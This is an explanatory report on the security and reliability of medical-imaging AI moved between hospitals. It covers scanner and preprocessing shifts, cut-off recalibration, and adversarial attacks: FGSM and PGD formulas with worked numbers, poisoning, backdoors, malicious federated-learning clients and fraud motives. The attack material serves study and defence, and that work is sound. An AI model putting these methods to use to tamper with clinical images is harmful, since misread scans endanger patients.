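# Security risks of moving medical-imaging models between hospitals: scanners, preprocessing and shared architectures

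## How an imaging model reaches a second hospital, and who might attack it

Medical-imaging models are machine-learning programs that take a scan and return a finding, such as the probability of a collapsed lung or an outline around a suspected tumour. Developers train them on images labelled by doctors, often from only a few hospitals, and then offer them to many more. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,016 medical devices that contain machine learning. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76.5% of them were radiological. In 2023 NHS England began funding a single programme for 12 networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to adopt AI for chest diagnostics, which is evaluated in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools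 for chest diagnostics*.

A model that performs well at one site (a hospital or laboratory with its own scanners, software and patients) can perform badly at the next without anyone intending it. An attacker can also make it perform badly. The two problems involve many of the same mechanisms, which are easiest to see by following a single image.

### The path of one chest CT

In a chest CT, the scanner's X-ray tube circles the patient while a detector on the far side measures how much of the beam gets through at each angle. Software then reconstructs cross-sections from these measurements. Someone chooses the slice thickness and a filter, which either keeps edges sharp but leaves the image grainy or smooths it. A second hospital may use another make of scanner, a lower dose and the smoother filter, so its images of the same chest would have a different texture. This is called acquisition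 shift, a change in the images that comes from how staff took them and not from the patients.

The scanner writes the slices to files in DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. Each file holds a grid of numbers and a header. The header includes the scanner's make, the slice thickness and the two constants that turn the stored numbers into Hounsfield units, the density scale on which water is 0 and air about −1,000. The files then go to the hospital's image archive, or PACS. According to the consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a separately hosted AI platform then usually takes the images from the archive, analyses them and later deletes its copies. The final edition came out in October 2026, according to a notice from the TRFT Library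 and Knowledge Service (2026). NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes an additional shared platform that receives images from several trusts and forwards each to whichever product suits the body part and type of scan.

Before the model can run, a preprocessing pipeline has to turn the file into the kind of input the developers trained the model on. The pipeline decodes the file, converts the numbers to Hounsfield units, clips densities to a chosen range, resizes the slices to a fixed grid and rescales the values. Any of these steps may differ slightly at the second hospital, which might use another decoding library or resizing method, or have a scanner that fills in a header field in its own way. The scan can look ordinary on a radiologist's screen while the numbers that reach the model are wrong.

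Suppose the model returns a probability of 0.91 for a lung nodule. The result goes back to the archive as a DICOM object with the region marked. It also goes as a short text message to the radiology information system, which keeps the radiologists' worklist. The college wants this finished before a human reporter opens the scan, so that an alarming finding can move the patient up the list. A radiologist then writes the report and remains legally responsible for it.

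Every hand-over in this chain is part of the attack surface, the set of points at which someone could interfere. A software update on a scanner may change a model's inputs even if the model stays at the same hospital. The college's guidance for hospitals that already use AI, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, has an appendix on such updates.

### Accident, evasion, poisoning

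Many failures happen without an attacker. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse events reported to the FDA for devices that use machine learning. Over 80% of the events involved data acquisition, where the device captured no data or captured it incorrectly. That figure covers medical devices of all kinds, not only scanners, and includes only events that someone noticed and reported, so it might never reflect a nodule detector that misses a few more cancers on a new scanner.

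In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an image before it reaches the finished model, without changing the model itself. The alteration is typically an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the model err. In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts altered images, false labels or corrupted updates into the training, and the finished model carries the fault to every hospital that installs it. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the model works normally until a chosen pattern appears in the image. According to *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of 101 security and AI articles about healthcare, evasion requires control of the images at the time of use, while most poisoning requires control of some of the training data. Evasion with adversarial examples accounted for 43.8% of the studies, so there is much more evidence on evasion than on poisoning.

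### How an attacker computes the change

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the millions of numbers inside it, so as to reduce its error on labelled images. Evasion turns this round. The attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the image so as to increase the error. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

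Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and the sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image. The attack brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, choosing whichever raises the loss.

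Some invented numbers show why this works. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary grey-scale picture. If the gradient at each pixel has a size of 0.01 and stays roughly constant over so short a distance, the loss rises by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 10. For a classifier with the usual logarithmic loss, that increase turns a near-certain correct answer into a near-certain wrong one. If the signs are chosen at random instead, the effects of the pixel changes mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.04. Random noise of the same strength therefore does almost nothing, so a grainy scanner and an attacker are different problems even when their effects on the picture look equally small.

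Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

$x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step, usually smaller than $\varepsilon$. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, which alter no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection that gives the method its name. After each step, it moves any pixel that differs from the original $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The attack often starts from a slightly randomised copy of the image. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can handle models whose response is nonlinear, where a single long step might overshoot.

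In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02 to attack three of their own classifiers. Before the attack, accuracy was 91.0% for diabetic eye disease, 94.9% for collapsed lung on chest X-ray and 87.6% for melanoma. The attack reduced both accuracy and AUC to zero on all three. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

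Both formulas contain the weights $\theta$, so an attacker who has them can compute the gradient on the target model itself. This is a white-box attack. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows something useful about the model, perhaps its architecture or training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. An attacker without the weights usually trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, computes the perturbation on it and hopes that the perturbation also works on the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Definitions of these categories vary. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) count any attack without full access as black-box, and consider this the most realistic case for medicine. Finlayson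 and colleagues used a surrogate with the target's own architecture in their "black box" tests, which makes them grey-box under the three-way split. These attacks pushed AUC below 0.10.

That choice of surrogate was more realistic than it sounds. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that nearly all the most successful medical models published at the time used one of a few standard networks, pretrained on everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection and then adjusted to the medical task. An attacker could download the same pretrained network and start from there.

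### Federated averaging

Hospitals that cannot pool their scans can still train a model together. In federated learning each site, or client, keeps its images and shares only model updates. A central server sends out the current global model, the clients train it further on their own scans and return the new weights, and the server combines them, round after round. The standard rule for combining is federated averaging, a mean that counts each client in proportion to its data:

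$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n_1 + \dots + n_N}\, w_i$$

$N$ is the number of clients in the round, $n_i$ the number of training images at client $i$, $w_i$ that client's weights after local training and $w$ the weights of the new global model. If three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 training images, their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they return values of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90 for one weight, its value in the global model is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.51.

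Sending out the global weights is the step that matters most for security. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, assume a malicious client that sees nobody else's images but knows the architecture and receives the global weights each round. They describe this as partial knowledge, but it is enough to compute the gradient in the formulas above exactly, with no surrogate. In an internal evasion attack, the client uses its own copy of the model in this way to craft inputs that fool the other clients' models. A client can also corrupt the weights it returns, and averaging then passes a share of the corruption to everyone.

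### Who would want to

The 2018 paper by Finlayson and colleagues had already described who might profit from such attacks, with worked scenarios for skin, chest and eye images. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science* by medical researchers and lawyers, returned to the subject, starting with American billing. Insurers screen claims with software, and doctors already shape their claims to get past it. Some "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, and the article puts medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. Its most telling example is advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination, and to bill instead for the component diseases, such as hypertension. The recommended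 codes were true, but choosing them for their effect on an algorithm is not so different from choosing pixels for the same reason.

Their next examples involve images. If an insurer required a melanoma classifier to confirm a mole before it paid for the excision, a dishonest dermatologist would have a reason to perturb the photograph. If a regulator let software measure a treatment's result, a drug company might do the same to scans taken afterwards. Chest CT is an obvious candidate, since cancer trials often use it to measure how much tumour remains. The 2018 paper also describes an insurer as the attacker. If the rules required it to pay for eye surgery whenever a model found diabetic disease, it could save money by altering images of mild cases so that the model classified them as negative. The *Science* article adds a more sympathetic attacker, a doctor who manipulates an opioid-risk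 score for a patient in real need.

Chang and colleagues add patients, who might want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgical waiting list, and cybercriminals. Bortsova and colleagues draw a distinction that matters more in practice, between insiders, who have a financial motive and already have access, and outsiders, who must break in, for instance through an unprotected image server.

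Almost all of the fraud scenarios would work only if a payer or regulator let a model's reading of an image determine where money goes. They also rely on American fee-for-service medicine, as the *Science* paper acknowledges.

A simpler objection is that someone with that kind of access has easier ways to cheat or cause harm. The dermatologist can photograph somebody else's melanoma, and a saboteur can use ransomware. After a ransomware attack on pathology services in London, one NHS trust logged 122 patient-safety incidents and another cancelled more than 11,000 appointments, according to the news site The Record.

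Finlayson and colleagues had predicted the first half of this. They expected fraudsters to start by submitting images of other people's moles, and to turn to perturbations only after insurers began checking whose mole it was. They had argued in 2018 that X-rays and retinal photographs are about as individual as fingerprints, so a swapped image is detectable in a way that a perturbed one is not. Bortsova and colleagues gave another reason to prefer perturbations, which is that convincing signs of disease are hard to forge, whereas faint noise always looks realistic. That reason is weaker now, because *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to produce clinically plausible X-rays that fool a model.

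The reply about identity checks is better, but it applies only when an insurer verifies the patient, trusts the model and has no doctor look at the image. The objection mostly stands for an ordinary hospital. Where a radiologist reads every scan, an invisible perturbation fools only the software. It can then cause harm only by delaying the reading, as when the software misses a bleed and places the scan lower on the worklist, or by misleading a doctor who relies too much on the model.

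### Has it happened?

No well-documented adversarial attack on a clinical imaging model has come to light outside research. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that such attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context", and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), in its notice of the article, said much the same of adversarial examples in general. In August 2026 *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* still described the threat as one that could arise if an attacker altered images before they reached the model.

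One claim to the contrary comes from an anonymous writer in AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, dated May 2026, who describes an attack on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in the east of England, with 340 to 400 perturbed images over about six weeks. The account is not evidence, because it names no trust, vendor or source and provides no document to check, and no regulator or news organisation appears to have confirmed it. It also seems inconsistent. The attacker supposedly aimed for confident negative results, yet the vendor noticed the attack because scores were bunching in the middle of the range, though a clumsy attack might have that effect.

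Other fields have little more evidence of real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mainly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Some were the work of academics without malice, and others would not have served a real attacker's purpose. In computer-network security, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not find any attacker who computes gradients, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point.

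The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence for medical-imaging models than it would be for ransomware, whose victims receive a ransom demand. A perturbed scan looks normal, and a wrong score looks like any other model error. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that scanners store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that investigators could later compare it with what the model received. Without a similar record, a hospital would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

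## How scanner hardware changes a model's accuracy

To tell an attack from an ordinary error, a hospital would first need to know how much a model's scores change when only the scanner is different. They can change considerably, and the usual measure of accuracy often doesn't reflect this.

### What the hardware alters

A CT image depends on the detector, the dose and the reconstruction filter, or kernel. Smaller detector elements pick up finer detail. The dose affects the noise because X-ray photons arrive at random, and noise relative to the signal falls only with the square root of their number. Halving the dose therefore raises the relative noise by about 41%. The kernel determines how much of that noise stays in the image. All three factors change the image's texture, which a model that detects faint haze in a lung depends on, but they have little effect on the average density of a large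 region because the Hounsfield scale is fixed.

MRI has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale, so its pixel values are in arbitrary units that vary from one machine to the next. A 3-tesla magnet gives roughly twice the signal of a 1.5-tesla one. Tissue also takes longer to recover between radio pulses in the stronger field, so the same settings produce a different contrast between grey and white matter. Receiver coils pick up nearby tissue more strongly than deep tissue, so a different set of coils produces a different pattern of brightness across the same brain.

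Pathology slide scanners photograph thin sections of tissue, usually stained with dyes. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, attribute the differences between makes of scanner to the optics, which affect sharpness, the light source, which affects contrast, and the manufacturer's software for tasks such as compression. Equipment also matters for microscope images of blood smears. Salehi, Sadafi and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Feature Extraction for Single Blood Cell Image Classification*, list staining, illumination and microscope settings among the reasons a white-cell classifier from one laboratory is hard to reuse in another.

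How much a change of scanner lowers a model's accuracy seems to depend on the kind of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners, and found that performance fell in 11 of them. On average, it fell most for MRI, less for X-ray and very little for CT. The paper tentatively attributes this to some kinds of image depending more than others on settings that vary between scanners, which would fit with CT's fixed density scale. The ranking is only rough, because the 14 combinations are spread over three kinds of scan and several tasks.

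### The scanner as a clue to the diagnosis

Training does not distinguish medical patterns from other patterns. If most of the pneumonia cases in the training set came from one hospital, the model will probably learn to recognise that hospital's images, because doing so lowers its error.

In the classic study *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai and Indiana University. A network could distinguish X-rays from the first two systems more than 99.9% of the time. A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

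That drop alone could mean that Indiana's patients were harder to diagnose, so Zech and colleagues resampled the training images to vary how common pneumonia was at each of the two hospitals they came from. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those two hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one of them, the model's score on those hospitals' images rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve. Knowing which hospital an image came from now helped predict pneumonia, and the model used that information. Some of it came from the metal markers that radiographers place at the edge of the picture, rather than from the hardware.

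Foundation models might have solved this. Developers pretrain these large networks on huge image collections, and other groups then adapt them to their own tasks. A pathology foundation model turns each small tile of a slide into an embedding, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and a small classifier trained on the embeddings makes the diagnosis. One could hope that pretraining on slides from enough laboratories would produce embeddings that reflect the tissue but not the laboratory.

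de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on tissue from five cancer types and five centres. For each tile they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings. They then divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, and called the ratio the robustness index. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. At the other end was Phikon-v2, with 0.74. A simple classifier could read the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, while it got the cancer type right 83% of the time.

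When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 named the wrong cancer, the closest of the misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the tile in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Several of the same researchers then built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. It covers 28 tissue classes from 34 centres, and it uses a revised index that ignores uninformative neighbours:

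$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

$SO$ counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and $OS$ counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. Scores range from 0, for a model whose embeddings reflect only the centre, to 1, for one whose embeddings reflect only biology. The older index has no upper limit, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate-cancer benchmark, gives the range for PathoROB's 20 models as 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes one consequence of embeddings that reflect the centre, in which a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training.

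Centres differ in how they cut and stain tissue as well as in how they scan it, so neither benchmark shows how much of this is due to the scanner. A plot in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* by Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) suggests that a large part is. It shows Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centres. Tiles from the three centres that used the same model of scanner formed a single cluster. The other two centres each had a different scanner, and their tiles formed two separate clusters, one for each centre.

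### One slide on several scanners

Scanning the same slides on different machines is the cleanest way to isolate the scanner's effect. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast-cancer slides, each from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital, on five machines, two of which were the same Hamamatsu model. They computed embeddings with 14 networks, 13 of them pathology models and one trained on everyday photographs. They trained small classifiers on top of each network for five tasks, including tumour grade and hormone-receptor status, using a separate public collection of slides.

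AUC was broadly similar on all five scanners, although most of the networks were consistently worse at grading tumours on images from one low-magnification scanner. The networks' decisions varied much more between scanners. Thiringer and colleagues treated the scanners as five raters of the same slide and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task.

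For most pairs of scanners, the model's scores differed systematically, so the low kappa did not come only from random flips in borderline cases. When each slide's probability on one scanner was plotted against its probability on the other, the trend was off the diagonal. Scores from the two identical Hamamatsu scanners agreed almost perfectly, so noise from scanning a slide twice cannot explain the differences.

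Bigger and newer networks were not reliably more consistent across scanners. The most consistent were CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained on images paired with captions, but they were not among the best at the diagnostic tasks. Consistent results can also be inaccurate. The network trained on photographs showed fairly high agreement across scanners on HER2, a protein that guides breast-cancer treatment, even though its AUC was poor. Only 8.8% of the tumours were HER2-positive, and a classifier that labels nearly every tumour negative will produce consistent results on any scanner.

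Carloni and colleagues at the Korean company Lunit found a similar sensitivity in lung cancer. They scanned 323 specimens on six machines and used five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each specimen, they divided the spread of a model's raw outputs across scanners by their average size. The result averaged between 0.32 and 0.45 on the test specimens. Dividing this way inflates the figure for specimens near the decision boundary, where the average output is close to zero, so the measure is better for comparing models than for judging how serious the problem is.

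Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*. In controlled staining and scanning experiments on sarcomas, a rare and varied group of tumours, they found some foundation models robust. Including a few slides with varied stains in the training data helped. But their analysis focused mainly on accuracy, as Thiringer and colleagues point out, so it does not show whether the models' predicted probabilities also stayed stable.

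With older methods, a change of scanner could more than halve a detector's F1 score, which combines the share of targets it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) trained standard detectors to find dividing cells in breast cancer. Detectors trained on images from the same scanner as the test images reached an average F1 of 0.683, while those trained on images from a single other scanner reached 0.325. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the cut-off, so a poorly chosen cut-off may explain part of the drop.

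### Why AUC can hold while the alarm rate changes

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An alarm depends on whether a score passes a cut-off, and a new scanner can lower every score without disturbing the order. Here are ten invented patients:

| Patient | Has the disease | Score on old scanner | Score on new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.46 |
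| 4 | No | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 6 | No | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 7 | No | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 8 | No | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 9 | No | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 | No | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Four diseased and six healthy patients make 24 pairs. On both scanners, the diseased patient scores higher in every pair except that of patients 4 and 5, so the AUC is 23/24, or 0.96. With a cut-off of 0.50, the model flags patients 1 to 5 on the old scanner, catching every case with one false alarm. On the new scanner it flags only patients 1 and 2, missing half the cases. A validation study that reported only AUC would not detect this loss of sensitivity.

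The invented scanner produces the new scores by subtracting 1 from the logit of each original probability. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is the raw output of a typical classifier before it becomes a probability. Subtracting 1 from the cut-off's logit as well lowers the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.27 and restores the original five alarms.

Real scanners can produce much the same failure. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small, fast networks to imitate large foundation models at recognising dividing cells. They trained on images from two scanners and tested on a third, holding out each scanner in turn. The small networks ranked cells from the unseen scanner reasonably well, with an average AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 for one design. But on one of the unseen scanners, that design classified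 21% of the candidate cells as dividing when 35% actually were.

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial AI product on three years of mammograms from a regional British screening programme. At the prespecified threshold, the product would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further tests. A threshold fitted to the site lowered this to 13.0%, but the programme had recalled only about 5%. The product's recall rate also roughly tripled after the mammography machines received a software upgrade partway through the three years, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. The study was retrospective, so no woman was called back because of it, but in live use such an increase could quickly overwhelm a screening clinic.

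The alarm rate can also change for reasons unrelated to scanners. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), adding mammograms from outside collections to the training set lowered sensitivity at a fixed threshold from about 0.66 to between 0.53 and 0.55. AUC also fell, while specificity stayed about the same.

AUC can also fall when a model moves between hospitals. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested 15 foundation models on 15 public mammography datasets from 12 countries. They trained a simple classifier for each task on one dataset and applied it to the others. Average AUC fell by 0.092 for both breast density and BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. It rose by 0.017 for cancer, but this probably means little because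 the datasets define cancer differently and some contain far more of it than others. The datasets also differ in patients, labels and imaging technology (one consists of scanned film), so the drops estimate the combined effect of these differences and the change of scanner. AUC held up better in the experiments that changed only the scanner.

### Moving the cut-off

If the scanner has only shifted the scores, the easiest fix is to shift them back. A hospital with enough labelled local cases can choose a new cut-off directly, as de Vries and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimated the shift without labels. They ran the large foundation model on some unlabelled cells from the new scanner, then added to the small network's logits the single number that brought its probabilities closest to the large model's. With only five images, or about 150 cells, this method came within 0.005 F1 of a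 cut-off chosen with the new scanner's labels.

They then tried more resource-intensive repairs, one at a time. The table gives the average F1 on the unseen scanner for two small networks of different designs, both trained to imitate the foundation model H-optimus-0.

| Stage | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the other two scanners | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| With one number added to every logit | 0.762 | 0.801 |
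| With internal averages recomputed as well | 0.777 | not applicable |
| Retrained with unlabelled images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| The foundation model itself | 0.814 | 0.814 |

The third row applies to ResNet-18 because it rescales its internal signals with averages stored during training, and those from the old scanners do not suit the new one. For ConvNeXt-T, the single added number accounted for almost all of the improvement. The remaining gap to the foundation model may not all come from the change of scanner, since a small network might be somewhat worse on any scanner.

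The method assumes that the foundation model's own probabilities are reliable on the new scanner, and Thiringer and colleagues give reason to doubt that in general. Gao and colleagues first adapted their foundation models to the task on two scanners, which may have made those probabilities more reliable. One of the four models, UNI, had an unusually low cut-off, and the correction gained only 0.004 when UNI was the reference.

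A hospital with no such reference has to work out whether a fall in the alarm rate comes from the scanner lowering the scores or from the new patients having less disease. One common method assumes that the patients are the same and restores the old alarm rate. For ResNet-18, it did nearly as well as the reference when the share of dividing cells was close to that of the training scanners. When Gao and colleagues resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were dividing, its F1 was 0.061 to 0.083 lower than with the reference. Methods that assume the scanner leaves the scores unchanged and the patients differ failed even without resampling. On the scanner where the true share was 35%, they estimated 4% to 9%. A cancer centre that installs a model from a general hospital faces both changes at once, because it has a different scanner and sicker patients.

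### Is the shift a constant offset?

A single added number would be a complete repair if the scanner moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. Write $f_A(x)$ for the embedding of tissue $x$ on scanner A, and suppose that scanner B gives $f_B(x) = f_A(x) + d$, with the same $d$ for all tissue. A linear classifier multiplies the embedding by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, so its logit on scanner B is

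$$z_B(x) = w \cdot f_A(x) + w \cdot d + b = z_A(x) + w \cdot d$$

Because the term $w \cdot d$ is the same for every patient, it cannot change the order of the scores or the AUC, and moving the cut-off by $w \cdot d$ restores every alarm. In the ten-patient example, $w \cdot d$ was −1, so the cut-off would drop by 1. Subtracting $d$ from the embeddings instead would repair every classifier built on them at once.

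The idea that real scanners behave like this comes largely from another plot by Filiot and colleagues. They took 225 tiles of one colorectal cancer, computed H-optimus-0 embeddings from each of seven scanners, and projected them onto two dimensions. The clouds of points had much the same shape but appeared shifted relative to one another. This is weak evidence because the full embedding has 1,536 dimensions and the plot shows only one tissue, one stain and one model. Filiot and colleagues do not rely on it, and they conclude that correcting finished embeddings can remove only part of the shift. They infer this from a model they retrained, which became less sensitive to the scanner throughout its layers, not only in the last ones.

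*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* by Hou and Huang (2026) reports a more direct test. They learned a correction from pairs of scans of the same tissue and applied it to new slides from five scanners. It reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue on different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. Some of the remaining distance may come from slight differences in focus or alignment, which no correction could remove. The correction worked better when it drew on other regions of the same slide than when it drew on unrelated slides from the same scanner. If the scanner shifted every embedding by the same amount, unrelated slides would have worked equally well. The shift evidently depends on the slide too, perhaps because a darker stain and a brighter lamp interact.

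Gao and colleagues' table also shows that a constant offset does not describe the whole shift. Changing only the cut-off raised ResNet-18 from 0.725 to 0.762, the most any cut-off could achieve, and recomputing the model's internal averages raised it further. A constant offset is still a fair first approximation, since it explains why AUC holds and why moving the cut-off helps so much.

### Retraining the model to ignore the scanner

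The more thorough repair is to change the network through contrastive fine-tuning. This shows the network the same tissue from two scanners and adjusts its weights to pull the two embeddings together, while pushing embeddings of different tissue apart. Carloni and colleagues used this method to train a small extra network between the foundation model and the classifier. Measured variation between scanners fell by 8% to 69%, depending on the foundation model, and AUC for the EGFR mutation rose slightly with all five foundation models. Training on three of the six kinds of scanner cut variation across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five kinds. The pair of scanners that appeared most often in the worst combinations was two similar Leica machines.

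*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies the idea to the foundation model itself, so that every classifier built on it benefits. The method, called SPECTRA, trains under 5% as many weights as the original network has, using a public set of tissue sections that combines 13 staining protocols with seven scanners. Training excluded two scanners and three stains. On scanner-stain combinations that included at least one of these, the fine-tuned models found the matching tile among 256 candidates from another scanner at least 99% of the time, up from between 75% and 98%. However, the tissue had appeared in training, and only the scanning or staining was new. PathoROB's index rose for all seven models, by 0.048 to 0.366. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because the study also used this index to choose which version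 of each model to keep.

Filiot and colleagues report similar results across ten models. Fine-tuning raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved average results on most diagnostic benchmarks. They have released two of the models but not the recipe, an omission the SPECTRA paper criticizes.

Simpler image corrections can also help. *LUMINA* (2026), a mammography dataset covering several manufacturers, includes a method that matches the spread of brightness within the breast across makes. The method improved results across several tasks and networks.

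The benchmarks in the two fine-tuning papers measure how embeddings cluster and how well classifiers perform overall. None measures how many alarms a cut-off set on one scanner produces on another. SPECTRA even worsened calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, for several models. A hospital that installs a fine-tuned model would therefore still have to check the cut-off on its own scanner, and again after the manufacturer's next upgrade.

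## How preprocessing differences make a model fail

Two hospitals can use the same scanner and the same model weights, but if their preprocessing differs, the model can receive different input values at each. Often no error message appears, because a network accepts almost any grid of numbers of the right size and returns a probability whether or not the grid resembles its training images.

### From the stored file to a grey level

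The pipeline first has to decode the file, and files vary even within one collection. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used 3,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public Vietnamese collection. Of these, 1,033 were compressed with lossless JPEG 2000 and the rest were uncompressed, and their bit depth ranged from 10 to 16. A decoder that works properly recovers the original pixels exactly from a lossless file. With ordinary JPEG, the decoder rebuilds each block of pixels from a sum of cosine waves, and libraries take different shortcuts in computing that sum. Two libraries can therefore turn the same file into slightly different images, according to *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software.

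To convert decoded CT values to Hounsfield units, software multiplies them by the slope in the header and adds the intercept, also in the header. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, a common pair, a stored value of 1,064 means 40 Hounsfield units, typical of soft tissue. If a pipeline skips this step, it treats air (stored as 24) as slightly denser than water, and healthy lung (stored as about 174) as something like spongy bone.

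A header field in X-ray files states whether low pixel values mean black or white. In files marked MONOCHROME1 they mean white, and a program that ignores the field gives the model a negative of the image. *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a system for drafting radiology reports, points out that skipping either the inversion these files need or the rescaling causes a silent failure. Inverting every image would not solve this, because the mammograms in *Screening Mammography Breast Cancer Detection* (2023) included both kinds of file.

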